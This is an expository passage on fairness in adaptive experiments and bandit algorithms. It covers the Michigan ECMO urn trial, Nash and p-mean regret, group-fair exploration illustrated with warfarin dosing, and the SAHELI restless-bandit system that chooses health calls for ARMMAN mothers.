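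Timee then used TEC in one prefecture, Aomori, from 12 January to 11 February 2026 and kept the standard recommender in neighbouring Iwate. TEC increased the number of matches and reduced the share of active templates with very few recommendations. Workers were also more likely to save the templates they saw, apparently because the system repeated the same ones less often. Sekiya and colleagues detected no change in the share of places filled, which they attribute to workers needing time to build up their lists of saved templates. Because the test compared only two prefectures, a local event could account for some of the difference.

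Sekiya and colleagues warn that employers may see quotas as arbitrary if the platform sets them separately for each template. A formula based on recorded demand avoids those individual judgements, but someone still has to choose the weights. Sekiya and colleagues chose 50 and 125 because they performed best in the simulation among the values tried.

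## Early patients in an adaptive trial

A critically ill patient may have only one chance at the right treatment, unlike a seller who gets too little exposure one week and may get more the next. From 1982 to 1984, doctors at the University of Michigan ran a trial in newborn babies with failing lungs that shifted patients towards whichever treatment was doing better. The trial, reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985), compared conventional care (a ventilator and drugs) with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

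### Twelve babies and an urn

The trial assigned treatments as if by drawing balls from an urn, which began with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decided one baby's treatment, and the ball went back. If the baby survived, the statisticians added a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, they added one for the other treatment. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, random assignment would stop and every later baby would get that treatment.

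The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second had a one in three chance of conventional care, received it and died. The odds were then three to one in favour of ECMO, and the next eight babies all drew it and survived. Ten ECMO balls had then been added, so the last two babies got ECMO without a draw and also survived. If ECMO kept succeeding, the chance that all eight draws would favour it was 3/11, or 27%, so such a lopsided result was not rare. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that starting with two or three balls of each kind would probably have put more than one baby in the conventional group.

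Survival here meant leaving hospital alive. Three of the eleven ECMO babies died later, two after complications of congenital conditions and one at 18 months, after severe damage from a brain haemorrhage during ECMO.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the trial proved ECMO's benefit. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, replied that the trial showed very little about conventional care, because only one baby, the sickest in the trial, had received it. Critics also questioned the consent procedure. The doctors asked for consent only after the draw, and only from parents whose babies had drawn ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught parents a choice they might later blame themselves for.

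Ware and his colleagues then ran a second trial in Boston, where 11 of 13 similar babies had died under conventional care at two hospitals in 1982 and 1983. The trial assigned treatments at random in equal numbers until four babies had died in one group. By then, six of ten had survived on conventional care and all nine had survived on ECMO. The doctors gave ECMO to the next 20 babies, and 19 survived.

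The statistician Donald Berry, in a comment published with Ware's paper, argued that the earlier evidence was sufficient and that assigning babies to conventional care was unethical. *The Parachute Problem* describes a similar argument by Robert Truog, who considers it indefensible to deny newborns in a control group a treatment that might save them. Yet the Boston result shows why Ware distrusted past records. They had suggested a survival rate of about 15% on conventional care, but the rate in the trial was 60%.

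Doctors still disagreed about the evidence, and a much larger British trial followed. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reported that 54 of 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of 93 assigned to ECMO. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 fewer babies in the conventional group would have died. In their Cochrane review, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, Mugford, Elbourne and Field found a strong survival benefit across all four newborn trials but noted that two had unusual designs that were difficult to interpret.

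The Michigan rule protected babies inside the trial but left doubts that babies in later trials helped to resolve. Nobody can know whether a larger first trial would have ended the dispute. Ware calculated that ten babies in each group would be enough to test for a difference as large as 20% versus 80% survival, but he rejected that design for his own trial because eight or more babies might have died on conventional care.

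### A loss that later patients repay

Ordinary regret adds up everyone's losses, so a large loss to one early patient counts the same as tiny losses to many patients that add up to the same total. Suppose 99 patients each have an expected benefit of 0.80 and one has 0.01. A policy that gave all 100 patients the average, about 0.792, would have the same regret.

A long trial makes the early loss look smaller still. If ten patients each lose 0.79, they add 0.0079 to the average loss in a trial of 1,000 people and 0.0000079 in a trial of a million. Later patients dilute the early loss in the average, but the ten who bore it are no better off.

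Barman and colleagues propose a measure that gives more weight to the worst-treated patients. Each round is one patient, and $m_t$ is the expected reward of the patient in round t. *Nash regret* is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and the geometric mean of these expected rewards:

$$\mu^{*} - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Researchers also use the geometric mean to compare groups of patients, but here it compares people who arrive at different times. Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, extend the idea to the whole family of p-means, replacing the geometric mean with

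$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest value as p falls towards minus infinity. The choice of p makes a great difference for the 100 patients above, whose best available treatment gives 0.80.

| p | Mean | Score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.792 | 0.008 |
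| 0 | Geometric | 0.766 | 0.034 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| −2 | Inverse-square | 0.099 | 0.701 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0.010 | 0.790 |

One patient's near-total loss lowers the geometric mean by only about 4%. Most of these means also dilute a loss as the trial grows, and only the minimum does not depend on how many patients did well. With 9,999 patients at 0.80 and one at 0.01, even the harmonic mean is 0.794.

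### Expected benefit before the draw

$m_t$ is an expectation taken before the trial begins. It averages over everything that might happen to earlier patients and over any random draw for patient $t$. Two patients with the same $m_t$ may therefore get different treatments, and one may get the worse treatment.

Suppose that a trial uses the urn rule, and that 80% of babies survive on ECMO and 20% on conventional care, the rates that Ware assumed when planning the Boston trial. The first baby has an even chance of either treatment, so its chance of survival, $m_1$, is 0.50. The second has a 60% chance of ECMO and a 0.56 chance of survival, and the tenth has a 75% chance of ECMO and a 0.65 chance of survival. Over the first ten babies, the average chance of survival is 0.607 and the geometric mean is 0.606. Nash regret and ordinary regret are almost the same because no baby's chance of survival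 was very low before the trial began.

A trial that split babies evenly would give all ten an expected survival of 0.50. This is equal, but every baby after the first would have a lower chance of surviving than under the urn rule. The urn rule therefore has a higher p-mean at every p, except in the limit where the p-mean becomes the minimum and the two rules tie.

Neither calculation reflects the fact that one baby actually received conventional care. Barman and colleagues chose this deliberately. If they had used actual outcomes, a single death would have made the geometric mean zero, even in a trial that gave every baby the best treatment. As a middle course, they considered taking the geometric mean of the true success rates of the treatments patients received in each possible run of the trial, but they rejected this because it does not assess each patient's prospects in advance.

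*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) argues for judging a trial by the treatments its patients were actually assigned, because a trial happens only once and an average over sequences that never happened is a poor measure of how those patients fared. In the Michigan sequence, nine of the first ten babies received the treatment with an assumed survival rate of 0.80, and one received the treatment with a rate of 0.20. The geometric mean of those ten rates is 0.696, which is 0.104 below the best treatment's rate, while the ordinary average is 0.74. The paper proves that an algorithm can keep this shortfall, a stricter measure than Nash regret, almost as low as Nash regret with high probability in any single run, provided that every treatment has some positive benefit.

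### A short random start

UCB, which scores each arm optimistically, does well on ordinary regret but can fail completely on Nash regret. Barman and colleagues construct a case with one arm that always succeeds and one that almost never does. UCB still tries the bad arm at least log T times, or about seven times in 1,000 rounds. Each arm's results are nearly certain, so UCB would try the bad arm in nearly the same rounds if the trial were repeated. The patients in those rounds have almost no expected benefit, which pulls the geometric mean close to zero.

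The remedy is to explore at random. If the algorithm chooses between two arms with equal probability, every early patient has at least half the expected benefit of the best arm. As many patients or more may still receive the useless treatment, but nobody can know in advance which ones.

Barman and colleagues' algorithm first chooses randomly among the k arms for about $16\sqrt{kT\log T/\log k}$ rounds, then follows a modified UCB rule whose margin for uncertainty shrinks for arms with low average rewards. Its Nash regret is of order $\sqrt{k\log k\,\log T/T}$ per patient, which matches the best possible ordinary regret up to logarithmic factors. But the random phase is long, and would include about 101,000 patients in a trial with two arms and a million patients.

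Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, show that neither the modified rule nor the fixed random phase is necessary. Their algorithm assigns treatments at random until one has shown a clear benefit in enough patients, then switches to ordinary UCB. In the same two-arm trial, if the better treatment succeeded 80% of the time, the random phase would end after about 3,000 patients. Nash regret is still within logarithmic factors of the best possible. The method also allows individual outcomes to be negative, as when a treatment that helps on average harms some patients.

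### The price of stricter fairness

For negative p, the measure depends much more on the worst-treated patients. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, write q for −p and work out how much harder it then is to learn. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret per patient below the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k^{\max(1,q)}}{T}}$$

where σ measures the randomness of individual outcomes. The proof uses a trial in which one treatment has an average benefit of μ, the other k − 1 have none, and the algorithm does not know which is the good one.

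At the start, an algorithm can only guess which arm is good, so the first patient's chance of getting it is 1/k, averaged over the good arm's possible positions. With 100 arms, that patient's expected benefit is μ/100. If q is 2, the formula for $M_p$ squares the inverse of each patient's chance, so the first patient contributes 10,000 to the sum, while a patient certain to get the good arm contributes 1.

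The algorithm cannot quickly raise its chance of picking the good arm. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury prove that the information it gains in a round is at most proportional to that chance. Doubling the chance from 1/k takes on the order of σ²/μ² patients, however many arms there are, and each of them contributes about $k^q$ to the sum, for a total of about $k^q\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

Spread over T patients, this lowers the score by about $\sigma^2k^q/(\mu T)$, but never by more than μ. The loss is small when μ is large, because a large μ is easy to detect, and when μ is small, because there is little to lose. It is greatest at $\mu = \sigma\sqrt{k^q/T}$, where the regret is about μ. The usual bound for ordinary regret, $\sigma\sqrt{k/T}$, also applies, and the formula is the larger of the two.

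With 100 arms and q = 2, the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{10{,}000/T}$, compared with $\sigma\sqrt{100/T}$ for ordinary regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms and setting σ = 1, a regret of 0.1 takes 10,000 patients by the ordinary measure and a million by the stricter one. Few trials have 100 arms, but even with ten, the stricter measure needs ten times as many patients as the ordinary one. For q up to 1, which includes the harmonic mean, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

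Random exploration does not achieve this bound. It gives every patient only a 1/k chance of receiving the best arm until it has tested all the arms, so its guarantee is $\sigma\sqrt{k^{q+1}/T}$. In the example with 100 arms, guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 would take 100 million patients. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury propose the algorithm UCB-HARE, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

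UCB-HARE first puts the arms in a random order and treats patients in pairs. One patient in each pair gets an arm from a fixed schedule, which tests the second arm in the order half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The other gets the *anchor*, the arm whose benefit has the highest lower confidence limit, as long as that limit is above zero. If no arm qualifies yet, both patients get the scheduled arm. A coin toss decides which patient comes first. Once the algorithm has an anchor and has tested every arm enough, it switches to ordinary UCB.

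This works because the algorithm can start using a good arm before it has finished testing the rest. After it has thoroughly tested the first half of the order, there is a 50% chance that it has found the good arm, in which case at least half the patients receive it. A new patient's chance of getting the good arm is therefore at least 25%, compared with 1% under random exploration. This chance rises in steps as the algorithm tests more arms, and few patients have a chance near 1/k.

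In a single run on simulated data, 195 of 200 arms had a mean reward of 10 and the other five had means from 200 to 1,000. Patients' expected reward stayed at about 25 throughout the first phase of random exploration, while under UCB-HARE it rose in steps to 1,000. In other simulations, UCB-HARE's advantage grew with q, but at q = 10 and 20 regret depended almost entirely on the worst round, so it stopped falling much for either algorithm. The first patient gains nothing from UCB-HARE, because there are no earlier results to learn from.

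### Treatments that may do harm

All these guarantees assume that no arm has a negative average effect. The mathematics requires this because two patients who each lose 0.5 have the same product as two who each gain 0.5, and the geometric mean of one loss and one gain is not a real number. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury defend the assumption by arguing that doctors screen treatments for safety before a trial.

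Screening cannot guarantee that no treatment has a negative benefit, because a trial is often how doctors find out that a treatment is harmful. In the 1980s, some doctors feared that ECMO caused brain haemorrhages. If reward means survival, the assumption always holds because survival rates cannot be negative, but a treatment that cut survival from 80% to 20% would then count as having a benefit of 0.20. If reward means improvement over conventional care, the same treatment has a benefit of −0.60 and the measure no longer works.

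Moving the zero point can also change the result. Adding 1 to every benefit would remove most negative values and leave ordinary regret unchanged, but in the example of 100 patients it would cut Nash regret from 0.034 to 0.010. Someone has to decide what counts as no benefit, and setting that point lower makes an unequal trial look fairer.

A treatment with exactly zero benefit causes a different problem under Ghosh's measure. If even one patient receives it, the geometric mean for that run is zero, however well the other patients do. Under Barman and colleagues' measure, a small chance of receiving it has little effect on the score. If reward means improvement over conventional care, then conventional care has zero benefit, so any trial with a control group would get the worst possible score under Ghosh's measure.

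### What the early patient could still object to

Giving patients equal expected benefit addresses one complaint, that some had worse prospects simply because they arrived first. A fixed 50/50 trial meets that standard exactly, and an algorithm with low p-mean regret comes close while improving everyone's prospects. An early patient may still receive the worse treatment, but through a random assignment that was as fair as anyone could make it at the time.

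The complaint that a doctor withheld a treatment already known to be better is harder to answer. Ware, following the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, discusses *equipoise*, a state of genuine uncertainty about which treatment is superior. By the time the tenth Michigan baby arrived, all eight babies on ECMO had survived and the only one on conventional care had died, yet the tenth still had a one in eleven chance of conventional care. A calculation of expected benefit made before the trial would have averaged over all the results that might occur, including those that favored conventional care, but the doctors treating the tenth baby already knew the first nine results.

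Ware reports that some statisticians consider changing the odds an inadequate response to such evidence. They think a trial should keep the odds constant while randomizing is ethical, and then stop. His own design avoided a long period in which an occasional baby would receive what looked like the inferior treatment, but four babies died on conventional care before the assignment changed. Freedman's later standard would permit more randomizing, because it allows a trial to continue while the medical community as a whole is still divided, even if the doctors running the trial are not.

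A patient may also object to having had no say. *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?* (Picard, 2023) lists criteria for a fair experiment that include benefit to the participants, equal opportunity, limited collection of personal data, and a simple and transparent rule for assigning treatments. In a fixed trial, doctors can tell each patient the odds before asking for consent. Under an adaptive rule, the odds depend on when the patient arrives and how earlier patients fared, so doctors can announce the rule in advance but not the odds. They could tell each patient the current odds, but that would reveal which treatment is ahead, and many patients would then ask for that treatment.

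## Warfarin dosing and the groups that bear the cost of learning

When an algorithm learns by treating patients, some get worse treatment because they arrive early, and others because of the group they belong to. Warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors use to treat clots, could be an example. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can do severe harm. An algorithm learning to set the dose would have to try some wrong ones, and one group of patients might receive most of them.

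Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, propose a way to share the regret from exploration between groups. They also prove that the algorithms with the lowest total regret often share it as unfairly as possible.

### When one group does all the exploring

The simplest example has two equally common groups, A and B, and three arms, which could be drugs. Both groups can take drug 1, but only A can take drug 2 and only B can take drug 3. In the simulation, drugs 1, 2 and 3 have average benefits of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1. Drug 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the algorithm can learn this only by giving it to some patients.

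Trying drug 1 loses 0.5 in reward on a group A patient and 0.7 on a group B patient, but group A needs more tries because the smaller gap makes drug 1 harder to rule out. In the long run, ruling out a drug that is Δ worse than the best one takes about 2 log T / Δ² tries over T rounds. For 3,000 rounds, that is about 64 tries for group A and 33 for group B. After the 64 tries on group A, group B needs none of its own.

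Jung and colleagues studied this kind of free riding between separate decision makers. They found that in the simplest setting, the free rider needs to see only the other's choices, not its results. In Baek and Farias's example, a single algorithm creates the free riding, even if nobody intends it. UCB gives drug 1 to a patient only when the drug's optimistic score exceeds that of the patient's alternative. As the score rises, it passes 0.5 long before it could reach 0.7. A patient from group A then gets the drug, the margin for uncertainty narrows, and the score falls back. In the simulation, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200 rounds.

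### Regret by group and the Nash solution

The regret of group g counts only the rounds in which a member of that group arrives:

$$R_T^g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t:\,g_t=g} \left(\mu(a_t^{*}) - \mu(a_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $g_t$ is the group of the patient in round t, $a_t$ is the arm the algorithm chose, and $a_t^{*}$ is the best arm available to that patient.

A high regret doesn't prove unfair treatment, since some groups would lose a lot whatever the algorithm did. Baek and Farias therefore compare it with the *disagreement point*, a term from bargaining theory for what each party gets if no deal is made. Here it is $\tilde{R}_T^g$, the regret that the group would have if it learned only from its own members, using the best possible algorithm. The group's *utility gain* is the regret it saves by sharing data with the others:

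$$\text{gain}_g = \liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\tilde{R}_T^g - R_T^g}{\log T}$$

The lim inf equals the ordinary limit whenever that limit exists. The formula divides by log T because the regret of a good algorithm grows in proportion to log T.

The *Nash solution* is the policy that maximizes the product of the groups' gains. It applies Nash welfare to savings, whereas Nash regret applies the same product to patients who arrive at different times. John Nash proved in 1950 that, for a standard bargaining problem, this is the only solution with all four of the following properties. First, no alternative would help one group without hurting another. Second, groups in interchangeable positions gain equally. Third, the outcome stays the same if one group's benefit is measured in different units or from a different zero. Fourth, the outcome stays the same if an option that the parties would not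 have chosen is removed.

In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, Blanchard and Goyal (2025) propose minimizing the largest regret of any group instead. The table applies the long-run formulas to the two groups over 3,000 rounds.

| Policy | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 32.0 | 22.9 | 54.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
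| Nash solution | 23.9 | 11.4 | 35.3 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 18.7 | 18.7 | 37.4 |

The Nash solution gives about a quarter of the tries to group B. Group A then loses a quarter less than it would alone, and B keeps half of what it saved by free riding. Equalizing regret leaves B a much smaller saving, under a fifth of the regret it would have had alone. That rule doesn't account for B having the easier problem.

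Another rule from bargaining theory, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each group the same fraction of the most it could gain. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies this rule to prediction models that serve several groups. For groups A and B, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same split as the Nash solution, but the two can differ when there are more groups.

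### Why the cheapest policy is the least fair

Baek and Farias prove that the pattern in this example holds generally when each group has a fixed set of arms. If one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's best arm, that group gains nothing from sharing data under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret. Its zero gain makes the product of the gains zero, so the policy gets the worst possible score.

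The proof concerns an arm that is a poor choice for every group that can use it. Among those groups, the one whose best arm has the lowest reward loses least from each try. It also needs the most tries to rule the poor arm out, because the gap between the two arms' rewards is smallest. The policy with the least regret therefore gives all the tries to that group, exactly as many as it would need alone. The group with the worst options overall is in this position for every poor arm it shares, while the group with the best options has no lasting regret from any shared arm.

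A gain of zero isn't always unfair. If drug 1 were better than drug 2, patients in group A would take it anyway, and B would learn about it with no loss to anyone. Group A would still gain nothing, because B cannot take drug 2 and so has no information to offer. Every policy would then get the worst possible score on the Nash measure, whether it was good or bad.

Baek and Farias modify UCB to reach the Nash solution. Their algorithm, PF-UCB, makes about the same number of exploratory tries as UCB but divides them differently among the groups. It keeps estimating the split that would maximize the product of the groups' gains. When a patient arrives, it looks for an arm that UCB would currently choose for some group and that this patient's group has not yet tried its share of times. If there is one, the patient gets it. Otherwise, the patient gets the arm with the best record so far.

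In 500 simulated runs with groups A and B, PF-UCB had 4.7% more total regret than UCB after 3,000 rounds. The long-run formulas imply an increase of about 10%.

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the total saving from pooled data that is lost under the fair policy. It was 6.5% in the same simulation. In problems they generated at random, it depended on which groups could use which arms. When each group could use about half of ten arms, the median price fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with 50. When one group could use every arm and each of the others only two, the median rose from 33% to 52% as the number of groups grew.

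### The warfarin calculation

Baek and Farias applied the method to the records of 5,700 warfarin patients, collected by 21 research groups in nine countries. Each record includes the dose doctors eventually found to be right for that patient. The three arms are a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose (3 to 7 mg) and a high dose (over 7 mg), and the reward is 1 if the patient gets the right dose. The context is the patient's age, weight, use of the heart drug amiodarone, and variants of two genes.

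The study is a calculation from records, and no patient received a dose chosen by the algorithm. Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the whole dataset, treated it as the truth, and computed each group's long-run regret under each policy, without running the algorithms on a sequence of patients. The results are multiples of log T, so if the formula held for 10,000 patients, a gain of 23.7 would mean about 218 more correct doses.

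They first grouped patients by race, using the labels A, B and C.

| | Race A | Race B | Race C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Regret under the cheapest policy | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Regret under the Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |
| Gain under the cheapest policy | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Gain under the Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

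Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C bears 90% of the regret and is barely better off than if it had learned alone. The Nash solution more than triples C's gain, while the total gain falls by only 0.8%. Most of the loss from this change falls on group B, and C still bears more than two-thirds of the total regret. Group A ends up with no regret because it had the least to gain from sharing, and the Nash solution maximizes the product of the groups' gains, which gives a lot of weight to small gains.

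The fair policy has a smaller effect when the same patients are grouped by age. The gain for patients under 70 rises from 13.1 to 15.4, while the gain for older patients falls from 54.9 to 48.7. The total falls from 68.0 to 64.1, a loss of 5.7%, although the paper gives it as 6.1%. Its text also names race B and the older patients as the groups that benefit from the fair policy, but the figures show that race C and the younger patients do.

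Baek and Farias attribute the smaller effect to the context including age but not race. Patients of different races can have identical contexts, so what the algorithm learns from one directly helps the other. Patients on opposite sides of 70 never do, so less of the learning carries over.

The two analyses can't be compared directly, however. The policy with the lowest total regret ignores groups, so with the same patients and model, its total regret should be the same whether patients are divided by race or by age. It is 78.6 in the race analysis and 174.8 in the age analysis, which suggests that the models differed in some way the paper does not describe.

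The reward also treats all wrong doses alike. A dose that is too high can cause bleeding and one that is too low can leave a clot untreated, so two groups with equal regret might suffer different harm. Because the races are identified only by letters, a reader can't tell which patients the lowest-regret policy would burden.

### When a majority's data harm a minority

Sharing data can leave a group worse off than learning alone, though it has not in the cases so far. Raghavan and colleagues call this a negative *group externality*, the extra regret that a minority bears when an algorithm also serves a majority.

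In their example, an algorithm directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 19 in 20 can reach only the bottom bridge, and the rest can reach either. The algorithm has a choice to make only for the drivers who can reach both.

Suppose the top bridge is slightly better. If the algorithm serves only the minority, it has plenty of data on the bottom bridge and little on the top one. Because it is optimistic about options with little data, it correctly sends the drivers who have a choice over the top bridge. When the majority joins, the algorithm has more data on the top bridge than on the bottom one, so the same optimism sends the same drivers over the bottom bridge. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps instead.

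The harm in this example is small. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, so that the algorithm can never reliably detect it. With a million drivers, the difference is 0.001 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they can lose at most 2.5 units of reward.

Baek and Farias reply that the harm depends on the difference shrinking as the number of drivers, T, grows. If the difference stays fixed as T grows, steady traffic on both bridges lets the algorithm learn which is better, and the minority's regret divided by log T goes to zero. Without the majority, the drivers with a choice would sometimes have to test the top bridge themselves, so in the long run the majority can only help them.

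This reply is correct for the long run, but it doesn't help people in a short trial. Suppose the bridges are treatments, the better one succeeds 10 percentage points more often, and patients arrive in the same proportions as the drivers. In a trial planned for 100,000 patients, if the observed averages matched the true success rates, Slivkins's version of UCB would give the worse treatment to everyone with a choice, about 70 people, until about 27,000 patients had arrived. A trial with 1,000 patients would end long before the algorithm corrected itself. Baek and Farias's measure would not count the loss in either trial, because it ignores any regret that grows more slowly than log T.

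They leave an extension to a fixed number of rounds for future work. Blanchard and Goyal provide guarantees for a fixed number of rounds for their own objective, the largest regret of any group. If all groups can use the same arms, sharing data divides each group's worst-case regret by the square root of the number of groups, so four groups would each lose about half as much as they would alone.

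Short trials are still a problem. The algorithm in Blanchard and Goyal's proof starts by trying every arm more than 960 log T times. Over 3,000 rounds, that is more than 7,600 tries of each arm, more than two groups could make between them. Blanchard and Goyal did not try to make these constants small, and a practical version might need far fewer tries. Their model also lets every group choose an arm in every round, so it does not cover groups that are small because few of their members arrive.

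### Equal average reward

*Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* compares groups by the rewards they receive instead of what they lose, and requires the expected average reward to be equal across groups. The paper tested its corrected version of contextual UCB by recommending educational videos to simulated students, whose features came from census records. The reward depended on the video's rating, the student's education, and whether the student and the speaker had the same gender.

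When 70 of the 100 videos had female speakers, ordinary contextual UCB gave women an average reward of 0.839 and men 0.802. The correction gave both 0.819, and the average loss compared with the best video rose only from 0.050 to 0.052. With equal numbers of male and female speakers, the same correction lowered both averages to 0.709, from 0.824 for men and 0.812 for women. A weaker correction might have avoided some of this drop.

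Equalizing average reward and sharing exploration fairly have the most different effects when the groups' best options differ. In the example with three drugs, group A can get at most 0.5 on average and group B can get 0.7. The only way to equalize them is to give B the useless drug two times in seven for as long as the algorithm runs. Over 3,000 rounds, group B loses about 300 units of benefit and group A gains nothing. The Nash solution raises total regret by about 3.

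The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose each group's own drug has a benefit of 0.5, and the algorithm tries drug 1 only on group A. The groups' average rewards differ by about 0.02 after 3,000 rounds and by about 0.0001 after a million. The algorithm is almost perfectly fair by the standard of equal reward, even though only patients in group A received the useless drug.

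Baek and Farias measure only the unfairness that comes from learning. If the algorithm knew all the benefits from the start, nobody would need to explore and that unfairness would disappear, but group A would still lack a drug as good as B's. A clinic would want to know about that gap too, though the remedy is to find a better drug for A, not to give B a worse one. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees each treatment a minimum share of the patients in every subgroup instead of using either measure.

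All these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. *Ethical Bandits* (Rombach, Liberali and Li, 2025) studies online platforms that are not allowed to use such data and can feature only a few items, the same ones for everybody. The algorithm learns to feature what the majority likes, so it neglects the minority more as data accumulate, whereas the harm in the bridge example fades.

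## Health calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded phone message with health advice. Its health workers also make live calls to encourage the women to keep listening, but can call only a few hundred a week. From April 2022, a bandit system called SAHELI chose whom they called. SAHELI has served more than 350,000 mothers, as Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the project.

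SAHELI's reward is the number of mothers who listen, which is a proxy for their health and their babies' health. The system therefore sends calls to the mothers whose listening is most likely to change as a result, and these may not be the mothers who most need the advice.

### A bandit whose arms change by themselves

Each mother is an arm, and she is engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each week the algorithm picks K mothers to call, and the reward is the number of engaged mothers. This is a restless bandit because a mother may stop listening or start again whether or not anybody calls her. Each mother has four probabilities, which give her chance of being engaged next week depending on whether she is engaged this week and whether she gets a call.

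ARMMAN cannot learn these probabilities from a mother's own record, because most mothers have never had a call and about 22% leave the programme within three months. For the first field trial, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed when nobody called. They estimated the four probabilities for each cluster from its pooled records. A model then predicted a new mother's cluster from facts such as her age, education, income, language and who owned the phone. A few clusters had too few past calls to show how their members respond, so the researchers filled in those values with a rule of thumb.

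Even if ARMMAN knew every probability, it could not compute the best plan exactly. One group in the trial had 7,668 mothers, each engaged or not, which gives $2^{7668}$ possible combinations. The usual solution is an index that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which scores each mother separately.

### The Whittle index

Suppose the charity earned an additional reward λ, called a subsidy, for every week in which it did not call a particular mother. With a large enough subsidy, it would be better not to call her. The *Whittle index* of a mother in state s is the smallest subsidy at which calling and not calling are equally good:

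$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}$$

Here $Q_\lambda$ is the long-run value of an action when the subsidy is λ. Each week the system calls the K mothers with the highest indices. This plan is usually optimal or close to it.

In the following example, a call has no effect on a mother who is already engaged, and later weeks count as much as earlier ones.

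| | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week if not engaged, without a call | 20% | 5% |
| The same chance with a call | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of listening next week if engaged | 80% | 60% |
| Share of weeks engaged if nobody ever calls | 50% | 11% |
| Whittle index when not engaged | 1.0 | 0.22 |

A call raises A's chance of listening next week by 0.4. If she does listen, her chance of listening the week after is 0.8 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.6, and the gain shrinks by the same factor each week. The call therefore brings

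$$0.4 \times (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + \dots) = 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0$$

additional engaged weeks on average. The same calculation for B gives 0.1 × 2.22, or 0.22. A call triples each mother's chance of listening next week, but A's index is four and a half times as high as B's because she starts from a higher chance and keeps listening for longer.

When both have stopped listening, A gets the call first. If the service can make 225 calls a week and at least 225 mothers like A are not engaged, no mother like B ever gets one, even though B, unlike A, would hear almost nothing without help.

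### Three field studies

In the first trial, Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 mothers at random into three groups. ARMMAN called mothers in one group only if they requested it. In the other two, health workers made an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks from April 2021. The bandit chose which mothers to call in one of these groups, and in the other the workers called mothers in order of enrolment.

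Each week, the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were engaged than at the start, and they added up these engagement drops. A mother who stops listening for five weeks therefore counts as five drops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops.

The second trial split 9,000 mothers equally into three groups to compare two versions of the bandit, each making 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a control group. The control group had 1,765 drops.

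| Trial | How mothers were chosen | Drops prevented | Share of the control group's drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,003 mothers | Order of enrolment | 101 | 5.2% |
| 23,003 mothers | Bandit, two-stage method | 622 | 32.0% |
| 9,000 mothers | Bandit, two-stage method | 181 | 10.3% |
| 9,000 mothers | Bandit, decision-focused learning | 560 | 31.7% |

The two-stage method first trains a model to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible, then computes the indices from its predictions. But a prediction error matters only if it changes who gets a call. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) developed *decision-focused learning* for this problem in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. It trains the model so that the choices based on its predictions would have produced the most listening in past records. To make this possible, it replaces the sharp cut-off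 after the top K mothers with a gradual one, so that a small change in a prediction causes a small change in the estimated result. On past data, its predictions were slightly less accurate than the two-stage method's, but they led to better choices.

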